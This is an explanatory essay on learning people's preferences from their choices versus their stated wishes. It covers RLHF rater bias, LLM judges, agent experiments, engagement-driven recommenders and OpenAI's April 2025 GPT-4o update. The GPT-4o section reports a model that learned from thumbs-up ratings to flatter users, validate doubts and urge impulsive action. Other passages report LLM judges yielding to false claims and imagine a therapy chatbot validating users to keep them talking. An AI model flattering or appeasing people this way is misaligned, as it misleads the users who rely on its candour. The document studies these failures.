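Developers can reasonably expect random errors in ratings to cancel because they collect a great many comparisons, but systematic errors remain. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) applies this distinction to raters' states of mind. Moods that come and go independently average out, but a lasting state that pushes choices one way does not, even if the raters never influence one another. For example, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that strain from reading distressing material might make raters favour more emotionally intense answers. They offer this as a hypothesis to test, and have no data showing that it happens.

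Both cases appear in the PluriHarms scores, where the effects of rewording cancelled out for the app but not for the reactor. The reply therefore holds for only some items, and a developer can't tell which without collecting repeat ratings or ratings of reworded items.

A more sophisticated reply is to extend the Bradley–Terry model with a separate reliability for each rater or an adjustment for each item. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that these extensions could fit the inconsistencies, but object that an answer with no opinion behind it should have no influence, whereas an answer that depends on the wording contains some information if the wording is held fixed. An adjustment for wording could capture the second case if the dataset records which wording each person saw. It would estimate the difference between the average scores for the two reactor requests, but could not establish whether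 80 or 65 is the score people would endorse.

Inattention is the simplest explanation, and it surely accounts for some cases, such as the score of 47 for an answer that only repeated the question, but it doesn't seem to account for most. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks. In the kidney study, everyone in the analysis had passed such checks, and people who took longer over their choices were, if anything, slightly less consistent.

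Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that checking raters' consistency by repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 rating job would add $250 to the cost. The repeated items would expose raters who answer almost at random, but separating non-attitudes from constructed preferences also requires rewording some items.

### Trusting some comparisons less

A developer who suspects a comparison can keep it but give it less influence. That is the method of Horter and colleagues, who lower β when a second language model, acting as a judge, suspects that a bias explains the rater's choice. If D is the judge's estimate of the probability of bias, the comparison gets

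β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, for example, a choice with a 20% probability of bias gets a β of 0.95, and one with an 80% probability gets 0.05. The judge assesses the answer that the rater chose, and not just the question. A rater who avoids the trap in a tricky question therefore keeps nearly full influence.

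Their larger test used about 30,000 questions designed to provoke 30 different biases. When biased labels outnumbered correct ones by three to one, a language model trained with the adjustable β answered correctly 67.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% when β was fixed at 1. Before this training, the model answered correctly 42.4% of the time. The adjustment also helped when biased and correct labels were equally common, with 82.7% correct answers compared with 47.9% for the fixed β.

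These gains depended on how well the judge recognised each kind of bias. For the 21 kinds that it recognised more than 85% of the time, the rate of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points. For the four kinds on which its accuracy was below 55%, the rate rose by at most one point. The labels were artificial, since the researchers set how often the biased answer won. The experiment therefore does not show how many of real raters' inconsistent choices are errors that a judge could recognise.

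Someone also has to decide what the judge should treat as an error. Horter and colleagues admit that overruling people's stated choices risks paternalism, and defend it only where long-running psychological experiments have found that people choose less rationally. That defence helps less when a rater prefers a comforting answer to a blunt one, because this preference could be a bias or what the rater wants from a chatbot. Even in the laboratory, many people stood by choices that are mistakes by textbook standards.

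Language models can be swayed when they act as judges. Wu also tested 15 of them by calmly telling them that they had preferred the answer they had just rejected. Nine nearly always objected, but the other six accepted the false claim in 4% to 33% of cases. When the experimenter instead argued for the rejected answer, the median model gave way 91% of the time.

In practice, developers make many of these decisions before the first comparison. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF: "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". The researchers wrote the instructions, answered raters' questions about difficult cases, and tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. They could therefore reject an applicant whose views were steady but different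 from theirs and accept one who wavered but usually agreed with them.

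## Experiments comparing people's choices with their stated wishes

Because people's choices can mislead a system, it could ask them what they want instead. Their answers may also be misleading, since people may struggle to put their preferences into words or may describe the person they would like to be. Several recent experiments compare what a system can learn from each source.

### Showing an AI agent and telling it

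In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) used lotteries to compare the choices and stated wishes of 267 American adults. Each participant first chose between two lotteries 13 times. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They had to spend at least a minute writing and could look back at their choices as they wrote. Next they decided whether an agent should work from their choices or from their instructions. Finally they made 13 new choices, without knowing that the researchers would use these to score the agents.

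The payments gave people a reason to take each step seriously. On top of a fixed $5, each participant received the outcome of one lottery from the new pairs. Chance determined who chose that lottery: the participant, an agent that had seen only their earlier choices, an agent that had seen only their instructions, or whichever kind of agent they had picked. Someone who wrote careless instructions could therefore end up with a lottery they didn't want.

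The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic:

| What the agent had to go on | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |

The difference between 74% and 71% is statistically clear but amounts to less than half a choice in 13. Two choices were enough to predict as well as the instructions did, provided they came from the harder pairs or from pairs that tend to produce choices like Allais's. Ellis and Huang also fitted a standard economic model, expected utility with random errors, to each person's 13 choices. It predicted 75% of the new choices, so the language model had no advantage over a much simpler method.

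To find out why the instructions did worse, Ellis and Huang had Claude write some after seeing a person's 13 choices and the same directions the participants received. An agent with Claude's instructions did about as well as one with the choices themselves. These instructions were more than six times as long as people's and used the words "expected" and "value" far more often. Ellis and Huang conclude that words can convey the preferences but people have trouble finding them. That seems right for preferences that the choices reveal, but Claude's instructions could only summarise those choices and would leave out any wish they had not shown. The result also depends on which model writes the instructions. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote the instructions and acted on them, it predicted 71% of choices, no better than with people's own instructions.

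The agent with choices had its largest advantage over the agent with instructions for people who often chose as Allais predicted, or in the reverse pattern. The first 13 pairs gave each person four opportunities to do so. For people who never did, the two agents were about equally accurate. Each time someone chose this way went with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 percentage points for the agent with instructions and 2.6 points for the agent with choices, which implies a gap of about 7 points for someone who did so all four times. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more to explain, because they may have to describe how they treat probabilities as well as how much they value different sums of money. People who maximise expected utility only have to convey how much they value the money.

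The agent with choices did better for 46% of participants, the agent with instructions did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. People could not reliably tell which agent was better for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the more accurate agent, which is not significantly better than chance.

The two agents disagreed on about a quarter of the new choices. When Ellis and Huang gave Claude both the choices and the instructions, it followed the instructions in 67% of these cases. GPT-5.4 did so in 49% of the cases where its own two agents disagreed. A user who supplies both may therefore get different decisions from different companies' models.

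### Predicting a choice and serving the chooser

Ellis and Huang scored the agents against what people chose later, so they measured how well the agents predicted choices. An agent that reproduces a person's mistakes does well on this measure. For example, a smoker might smoke on 95 days out of 100 and say they want to quit. An agent that has seen the log of these choices and buys cigarettes every day will match 95% of them, while an agent that has heard only the wish to quit and never buys any will match 5%. If the smoker is sincere, the second agent serves them better despite its lower score.

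When Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants saw that their choices between lotteries broke a rule they had endorsed, they changed the choices to fit the rule in nearly half of cases. In those cases, an agent that had followed the rule from the start would have made the choice they came to prefer, and would have lost a point for it. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that when temptation or a wish to look good makes people's choices differ from what they say, it may be unclear what they truly prefer.

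Researchers can tell whether an algorithm serves people, rather than just predicting their choices, only by measuring something besides those choices. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) did this with news articles in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read each of 52 articles and how much they would "ideally" want to. They used the answers to train models that predict both ratings from a person's reactions to other articles. Then 6,488 new people reacted to 42 articles and received a recommendation for another one, based on their predicted actual preference, their predicted ideal preference, or chance.

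For 2,504 people, the actual and ideal predictions pointed to different articles, and it mattered which one they received:

| | Recommended by actual preference | Recommended by ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
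| Would use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Everyone eventually had to read the recommended article, so the ratings don't come only from people who wanted to read it. A company that chose between the recommenders by counting clicks would pick the one that left people feeling worse off.

This is the most direct evidence that predicting people's choices can fail to serve them, but it rests on what people said just after reading one article. The ideal recommender was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, while the actual one was more likely to suggest a story about a paternity scandal. Someone who thinks they ought to want the finance tips may also think they ought to feel better off for having read them. The loss of enjoyment also matters.

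*Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophical paper, argues that behaviour can't reveal second-order preferences (preferences about which preferences to have), and that a recommender which respects them can hardly avoid asking people about them. Khambatta and colleagues still had to ask some people about their ideals, but their models then predicted new participants' ideals from their reactions alone, including which articles they said they would save for later. This works only to the extent that people who react alike also have similar ideals.

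### Asking about one film at a time

Ellis and Huang asked for general instructions, which are hard to write. People may do better when they have to judge only one thing. MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommendation site, asked its members to predict their ratings of particular films they hadn't seen. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found 551 cases in which a member rated the film at least a day after predicting their rating.

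The members' guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with their later ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions and between 0.54 and 0.59 for the recommenders that Chen and colleagues trained on up to 33 million ratings. Adding the guess to all the information available to these systems reduced the average squared error by 26%. A member's guesses about other films were no substitute, so the site would have to ask about each film it might recommend.

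For pairs of films that a member later rated differently, the member's guesses gave the correct order 72% of the time and the trained recommenders 64% to 67%, a difference that could be due to chance.

People may rate a film to agree with their own earlier guess. Chen and colleagues checked this with 238 films that members said they hadn't seen but had rated at least a month earlier. The guesses couldn't have influenced these old ratings, and the two still had a correlation of 0.67, although some members may have half remembered the film. For these films, which many people had rated, the machines' predictions were at least as accurate as the members' guesses.

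A more serious limitation is that members ignored 98.8% of the three million prompts, and only about 2% of the guesses led to a usable rating. People mostly watch what they expect to like, so the results are weak evidence about films that members skipped because they expected to dislike them. The low response rate also suggests that a site can't count on getting an answer whenever it asks.

### Feeds built on stated values

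*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. Participants first had a minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts, according to how much they wanted similar ones in their ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources but did not engage more with posts from such sources.

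In interviews, each participant arranged a feed from 15 posts for an imaginary young person, such as a liberal activist or a young conservative. Kim and colleagues compared each feed with a ranking of the same posts by their original engagement on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled this ranking less than random feeds did. They put more trustworthy sources at the top and had a similar mix of left-wing and right-wing sources. Most participants found their own feed more satisfying.

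These results can't show how common such a conflict is, because Kim and colleagues deliberately left out the four people who didn't show one. The interviews also don't compare a person's wishes with that person's own behaviour, because the participants were designing for someone else and the rival ranking came from the reactions of Facebook users in general. People may also like a feed better because they made it.

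Four participants produced feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, thinking like a company that wants to keep people on its site. The other two said they wanted a trustworthy feed but couldn't build one because they didn't know which outlets were reliable.

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, leave that part to a machine. They use 19 basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as caring, tradition and wealth. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 for how strongly it expresses each value, and the user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1. The post's rank depends on

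the sum over values of (the user's weight × the post's score).

If someone gives caring a weight of 1 and wealth a weight of −0.5, a post that scores 4 for caring and 2 for wealth gets 4 − 1 = 3 points.

In the first experiment, 141 people saw two versions of their own feed from X. One kept the platform's order and the other ranked posts by a value the person had rated highly in a questionnaire. People correctly identified the second version 76.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. They recognised their own feed 72.6% of the time if they had changed one slider and 61.5% if they had changed more than one.

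Among people who could use all 19 sliders, the new order of posts had an average rank correlation of only 0.06 with the platform's order. Shuffling the posts at random would also give a correlation near zero, so people's ability to recognise the results is better evidence that the sliders worked. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether a feed reflects the values a person declared, but not whether people would choose it day after day or be better off with it. Each person used the system in only one session.

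### Treating a conflict as a reason to ask

Choices are easy to collect, predict further choices well, and can reflect preferences that people find hard to describe. Statements can express aims that a person keeps failing to act on, and answers to specific questions can add information that past behaviour lacks. When choices and statements disagree, at least one of the system's assumptions is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which one.

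Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, consider what a system should do when a person's choices conflict with their stated wishes. For example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. The usual Bayesian method would multiply the probabilities from the two sources. But each source gives very low probability to the objective the other implies, so every possible objective ends up with a tiny probability, and the calculation may pick one for no good reason. Krasheninnikov et al. propose that the system instead become less certain and give substantial probability to both objectives and to compromises between them.

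In another of their examples, an assistant is booking a flight for Alice. She says she wants the shortest one, but she has usually bought cheap ones. Her statement suggests that she loses 9 points for each hour and 1 for each dollar, while her past choices suggest the reverse. (The prices are unrealistically low to keep the numbers simple.)

| Flight | Value if her statement is right | Value if her choices are right | Average |
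|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | −18 | −50 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | −35 |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −40 |
| $9, 1 hour | −18 | −82 | −50 |

If the assistant thinks the two are equally likely and can't ask, its best option is the $2 flight, with an expected value of −35. If it asks and Alice answers correctly, it can get −18 either way. Asking therefore gains 17 points, so the assistant should ask unless interrupting her would lose more than that. If it were 95% sure that her statement was right, it would book the $9 flight and expect about −21, so asking would gain only about 3 points. If both sources lead to the same action, it has no reason to ask.

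Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, built a system that asks such questions while people watch YouTube Shorts. If someone watches several video-game clips and then dislikes one, it may ask whether they want to avoid video games. Eight people used this system for up to five half-hour sessions over ten days, while seven used a version in which they had to open a settings page themselves. People in the first group refined their stated preferences 11.5 times on average, and those in the second 0.14 times. Videos of the kinds people had asked to see more of made up 49.3% of the first group's feeds and 20.3% of the second's. The questions probably account for only part of that difference, because the first group's version also steered YouTube's recommendations in the background by simulating views and likes.

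Asking won't always settle a conflict. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants left more than a third of their conflicts unresolved. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) break an inconsistency into self-evident parts before they ask people to reconsider, which at least makes it less likely that someone leaves it unresolved because they didn't understand it. If Alice still can't say whether time or money matters more to her, the assistant can follow another suggestion from Krasheninnikov and colleagues and carry on with the task, but stop before any step that would close off one of the possibilities. It could compare flights and hold a seat, but it shouldn't buy a ticket she can't return.

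## Platforms and assistants that learn from user behaviour

Everyday systems rarely ask users about a conflict. Most record what people do and are designed on the assumption that people want more of it. In April 2023, Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a post or linger on it for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). Such a recommender "predicts clicks but hopes to identify preferences" (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023, *The Inversion Problem*).

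*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) considers a platform designed only to please its users but able to observe only how long they stay. This leaves out greed, which could otherwise be blamed for bad results, since advertisers pay for attention whether or not people are glad they gave it. The platform is like a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and kindly refills it, when the guest may have been hoping that someone would take it away.

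### A platform that only wants to please

In the model, a user views a stream of items, such as posts or videos, one at a time. The user's impulsive and reflective selves share control. The impulsive self reacts only to the item it has just seen. With probability p, this reaction makes the user move on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to continue.

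The reflective self gets an average value v from each item while it is interested. After each item, it stays interested with probability q. Every item also means giving up W, the value of whatever else the person could have done with the time.

A session therefore has two parts. The first lasts until the reflective self loses interest, which takes 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each of these items is worth v − W. The reflective self then wants to leave, but it can't do so until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. The user sees at least one extra item with probability p, at least two with probability p², and so on. The average number of extra items is p + p² + p³ + …, which equals p/(1 − p). Each is worth nothing to the reflective self and costs W. Adding the two parts gives

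expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p),

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. It knows roughly how sessions turn out and stays away if the expected utility is negative.

Suppose W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.9, so that the user wants to see 10 items on average:

| p | Extra items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
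| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| 10/11 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Above 10/11 | User stays away | 0 | 0 |

If the platform keeps trying more compulsive content, sessions will grow from 10 items to 20, and it will take each increase as a sign that users are happier. After one more small change, users will stop coming. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to heavy users who suddenly announce that they are deleting their accounts. If the platform responds by going back to the setting with the longest sessions, its users will gain nothing from being there.

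More compulsive content can be better for people if they also enjoy it more. Suppose v is 2 + p instead of 2. Utility then rises from 10 to a peak of about 14.7, when p is 0.68 and sessions last about 12 items. It then falls, reaching zero when p is 0.95 and sessions last more than 29 items. Session length keeps rising smoothly past the peak, so it doesn't show when utility has started to fall.

### Better content or more compulsive content

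Platforms usually test a change by showing it to a random group of users and comparing them with everyone else. Suppose a test finds that a change lengthens the average session from 10 items to 11. If the new content holds the reflective self's interest for longer, with q rising from 0.9 to about 0.91, utility has risen from 10 to 11. The test would give the same result if the content were more compulsive, with p rising from 0 to 0.5, but utility would then have fallen to 9.

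Looking at the length of every session instead of the average doesn't help a platform infer utility. The formulas for the two parts of a session are so alike that swapping p and q leaves the probability of every possible session length unchanged. For example, content with v = 2, q = 0.9 and p = 0.5 produces the same distribution of session lengths as content with v = 6, q = 0.5 and p = 0.9, but the first has a utility of 9 and the second a utility of 1.

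A platform that treats session length as a measure of value would make some mistakes even with users who have no inner conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where a single short one would have been enough. If v is 1.4, q is 0.95 and p is 0, the user watches 20 items for a utility of 8, when 10 better items would have given a utility of 10.

Other data can separate the cases. As content becomes more compulsive, people who have something better to do stop coming first. In the example with v = 2, someone with W = 1.5 stops coming once p passes 0.77, while someone with W = 1 keeps coming until p passes 0.91. If sessions are getting longer but fewer people are starting them, a platform has reason to suspect that it is making its content more compulsive. It could also insert a pause in the feed and count how many people leave at that point,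 or ask people how much they had meant to watch. If someone meant to watch 10 videos and watched 14, the 4 extra videos imply that p is 0.8.

The analysis so far assumes that the platform should serve the reflective self. Kleinberg and colleagues note that one could equally describe the person as having two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they treat the reflective self's preferences as the "actual" ones, which makes every extra item a loss by definition. If each extra item also gives the impulsive self 1.5 points of enjoyment, and that enjoyment counts, then each extra item adds half a point overall, and utility at p = 10/11 is 15 instead of 0. The sessions look the same whether or not the enjoyment counts, so ignoring it is a normative assumption in Armstrong's sense.

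That assumption has some merit, because the reflective self considers the whole evening while the impulsive self considers only the next video. But the reflective self can be too strict. Someone who feels guilty about every hour not spent working will put a high value on W, and a platform that defers to this judgement will reinforce their guilt.

### Users who try to steer the algorithm

People who understand that an algorithm is learning from them can choose with that in mind, for instance by skipping a video they would enjoy to avoid being shown many more like it. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) works out when this is worth the effort. In the model, the user's reflective self decides whether to start an item and the impulsive self decides how long to continue. The algorithm's objective is to maximise engagement.

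In one of Shirali's examples, a person wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. Once one of those songs comes on, the person keeps listening for a long time, so the algorithm has an incentive to play more. If enough listeners want calm music and would refuse the singer's songs, the algorithm will offer calm music from the start. Otherwise, this listener has to show that they are different by refusing a song they would have liked.

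Suppose a song by the singer is worth 8 points to the reflective self and a calm piece is worth 10. Someone who always accepts gets 8 points at every step. Someone who refuses gets nothing now and 10 points at every later step, because the algorithm has learned what they want. If the listener values each step at γ times the one before, refusing is better when

γ · 10/(1 − γ) > 8/(1 − γ),

which means that γ must be above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a planning horizon of 1/(1 − γ), so the listener has to look more than 5 steps ahead. In general the horizon must be longer than

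r_calm / (r_calm − r_singer),

where each r is the value of that kind of music. If the singer's songs were worth 9.5 points, the listener would have to look more than 20 steps ahead. A listener with a shorter horizon accepts every song, and the algorithm never finds out that they would have preferred something else. The people who most need to steer the algorithm, because they give too little weight to the future, are therefore the least likely to do it.

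A button for signalling disinterest makes it easier to steer the algorithm, even if pressing it is a nuisance. Suppose listeners lose 1 point by pressing it, and the singer's songs keep them listening twice as long as calm music does. They can press the button and still accept almost half of the singer's songs, because at that rate the songs bring the algorithm no more listening time than calm music would. The first step is then worth about 4 − 1 = 3 points instead of nothing, and the necessary horizon falls from 5 steps to 3.5.

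Shirali assumes that people know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm already knows how each type of user behaves. A real algorithm has to learn those behaviour patterns, and will probably need more than one refusal to do so. The model also applies to chatbots. A therapy chatbot might keep people talking by validating everything they say, even if this delays their progress. Someone who wants to make progress would have to turn down the comforting conversations, perhaps when they badly want comfort.

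### What Twitter's users said about their feeds

These models show that engagement could mislead a platform, but not how often it does. Milli and colleagues looked for this problem on Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm picked for each person. They also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts the person followed, which the person would have seen without the algorithm. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order and said for each one whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

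When asked, people liked the algorithm's choices only slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, and liked its political choices less, by 0.18. Judging by time spent would suggest a clearer preference for the algorithm, because Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site when it chose their tweets.

The algorithm's political tweets were 0.75 standard deviations angrier than the others. They were also more hostile to people on the other side and left readers feeling worse about those people. This fits the view that anger attracts replies from people who would rather not have seen the tweet. It doesn't prove it, because participants rated the tweets in a survey instead of scrolling past them, so nobody knows whether the people who rejected a tweet are the ones who would have replied to it.

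The comparison has other limits. Participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The latest tweets from accounts a person follows are also not a neutral baseline, because the algorithm had helped people find some of those accounts.

Milli and colleagues also reordered each person's tweets, about twenty per person, by how much the person said they wanted to see them. The top ten were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's choices, but almost entirely because people had rated tweets from the other side and tweets attacking their own side low. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's choices. Showing people what they say they want may therefore improve their mood without improving public debate.

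### People who pay to limit themselves

Answering a survey doesn't commit people to anything, so they may say they use their phones too much without minding enough to do anything about it. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, instead compared one choice with another. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

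A randomly chosen group could set daily time limits for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases people couldn't override it immediately. Setting limits was optional and brought no reward, but 78% of the group set limits that constrained their use and kept them until the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, they would have given up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

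People with consistent preferences would have no reason to pay for a limit on their phone use, since they could just put the phone down. The participants expected that they would want to use their phones more the next day than they wanted to when asked in advance. A platform's log of their use would show only what they wanted at the time they used it.

A second treatment tested whether use is habit-forming. For three weeks, some participants earned $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use, and they cut it by 56 minutes a day. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps less than the control group, by 19 minutes a day over the next three weeks and 12 minutes a day over the three weeks after that. If last month's feed has changed how much someone wants to scroll this month, a platform that learns from their scrolling is measuring a preference it has partly produced.

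Habit makes the effect of weak self-control build up over time. Allcott and colleagues modelled this build-up and estimated that, without self-control problems, people would use these apps for 48 minutes less a day, a fall of 31%. The 22-minute figure comes directly from the experiment, but the 48-minute figure also depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how demand responds to cost. Participants had volunteered for the study, and the surveys had guided them in choosing limits that matched the use they called ideal. Allcott and colleagues expect that simply offering the feature would have had a smaller effect.

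People also differ widely from the average. *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), reports that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Before the experiment, about 42% had expressed no wish to change how long they spent on their phones. A platform that cut everyone's use by 31% would be making the wrong cut for most of them.

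People can use something too much and still be better off with it than without it. The brief estimates that the excess costs American social media users about $20 billion a year in total, and cites estimates that a single platform gives Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of benefit a year. If 31% of a session is unwanted, the user in Kleinberg and colleagues' example sees about 4.5 extra items after the 10 they wanted, and still ends up with a utility of 5.5.

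### Choices made in a hurry

The platforms in these studies learn mostly from quick decisions, and people may choose differently when they take their time. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested whether this is true of prejudice. They asked 981 people to pick four films from a list, where each film appeared with the name of the person who had supposedly recommended it. The researchers used names that suggested a race and a gender, and assigned them to films at random. Some participants had 15 minutes and a slow timer, and others had 5 minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds.

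People with plenty of time were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the name of the person recommending it suggested someone from their own group. For people in a hurry, the difference was 3.1 points. Agan and colleagues then trained one recommendation algorithm on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones. The algorithm trained on hurried choices ranked films recommended by the user's own group 2.7 places higher than other films, compared with about 1 place higher for the algorithm trained on unhurried choices.

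The second experiment, with 753 white men, gave less support. The preference for their own group was 0.5 points among the men in a hurry and 0.8 among the rest, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero. Yet the recommender trained on the hurried choices favoured the user's own group more, by 3.3 places compared with 1.9 for the recommender trained on the unhurried ones. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages over many similar choices, so it can pick up a bias too small to detect in the choices themselves. But it can also pick up a chance difference in its training data and apply it to everyone, so I put more weight on the first experiment.

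Agan and colleagues next examined Facebook, where 662 American users shared their screens and rated how much they wanted to see posts from people in their News Feed. Among posts that a user wanted to see equally, those by friends of the user's own race appeared 1.19 places higher on average. In India, where the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims, the difference was 1.11 places. They found no such difference in People You May Know, the list in which Facebook suggests new friends. Users report thinking harder about whom to befriend than about which posts to react to, so one would expect this pattern if haste were the cause.

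The two lists differ in other ways, however. Agan and colleagues asked users how much they wanted to see each post, but asked how familiar they were with each suggested friend. The film experiment isolates the effect of haste much better, and the Facebook results show only that something similar may be happening on a large scale.

People can still be partisan when they choose slowly. The Twitter users who rated tweets one by one still preferred their own political side, and Milli and colleagues suggest that this preference may be partly deliberate. A platform therefore can't assume that quick choices are biased and slow ones aren't.

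Agan and colleagues propose a correction that needs only a small number of ratings. A platform would ask some users how much they wanted to see certain posts, then learn which kinds of post get more or fewer clicks than the ratings predict. It could then adjust the ranking of all similar posts, including those nobody has rated. The method treats the ratings as users' true preferences, though Agan and colleagues acknowledge that there is no definitive way to know what those are.

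### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chatbots can learn from their users too. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within four days because it had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

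OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and the update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each answer. These clicks come from the people the answers are for, rather than from paid annotators. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An extra signal can change which answer a model learns to give. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the ratings have a weight of w and the main signal has a weight of 1 − w, the flattering answer wins when 2w > 1 − w, or when w is above one third. The model therefore learns to be candid when the ratings have a weight of 30%, but to flatter when they have a weight of 35%.

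The usual checks didn't reveal the problem. The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, none of which measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval. It later called this "the wrong call" and said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

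A thumbs-up records how an answer seems at the time. If someone describes a plan to leave their job and the chatbot calls it brave, they may give the answer a thumbs-up that evening. If they regret the decision six months later, they are unlikely to scroll back and change the rating. It is natural to read this as a conflict within one person, like the gym membership.

OpenAI's account doesn't establish this, though. The company published no figures on how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed, and described its explanation as an early assessment. It also didn't report whether the users who approved of the flattering answers were the ones who later objected to them. Some users may have liked the update throughout, and others may have disliked it from the start. To find out whether individual users changed their minds, someone would have to ask them about the same answers again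 after they had acted on those answers.

*Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.17 million answers to questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. Answers with more votes tended to be more emotional and more memorably phrased than other answers to the same question, and if anything they contained slightly less explicit reasoning. A chatbot trained on such votes would probably learn to write that way. But the votes come from many different readers, and they don't show whether the popular answers served anyone badly.

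### Misreading users and profiting from them

A platform that misreads its users can behave exactly like one that exploits them. In Kleinberg and colleagues' example, suppose advertisers pay for each item viewed. A platform that understood its users perfectly and cared only about revenue would set p at 10/11, which gives the longest sessions possible without driving people away. The well-meaning platform that mistakes long sessions for happy users would choose the same value. If both then received reliable evidence of how much their users were gaining, the well-meaning one would cut p to 0 and accept sessions half as long, while the other would leave p unchanged.

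Neither the Twitter audit nor the experiment with time limits can distinguish the two. The audit compares the algorithm's output with users' wishes and contains no evidence of what the company knew or intended. The experiment measures a conflict within users that would exist whether the companies had overlooked it or were relying on it.

Experiments in which researchers build the algorithm themselves are more informative. Agan and colleagues earned nothing from their participants' clicks, so a profit motive can't explain their film recommender's bias. The same goes for the news recommender built by Khambatta and colleagues, which left people feeling worse off when it followed their predicted actual preferences instead of their ideal ones. These studies show that misreading users' behaviour is enough to produce a gap between what a system offers and what people say they want, but not how much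 of the gap on commercial platforms has that cause.

OpenAI's withdrawal of the update is the closest case to a test of how a company responds to better evidence about what its users want. OpenAI withdrew the update within days of seeing how the model behaved in general use, even though users had liked it in the company's own trials. This suggests that OpenAI had misread its users. But the evidence comes from OpenAI itself, and a company that cared only about revenue might also have withdrawn a product that was attracting public criticism.

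Courts can look for evidence of intent more directly. In March 2026, Meta and Google were found liable in *K.G.M. v. Meta* for deliberately designing addictive platforms, as Allcott and colleagues note in their policy brief. The finding concerns exploitation, which better preference learning would not have prevented. Exploitation and poor preference learning can also reinforce each other, since a company that earns more from longer sessions has little reason to look for evidence that its users wish they were shorter.

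## Which of a person's conflicting choices should count

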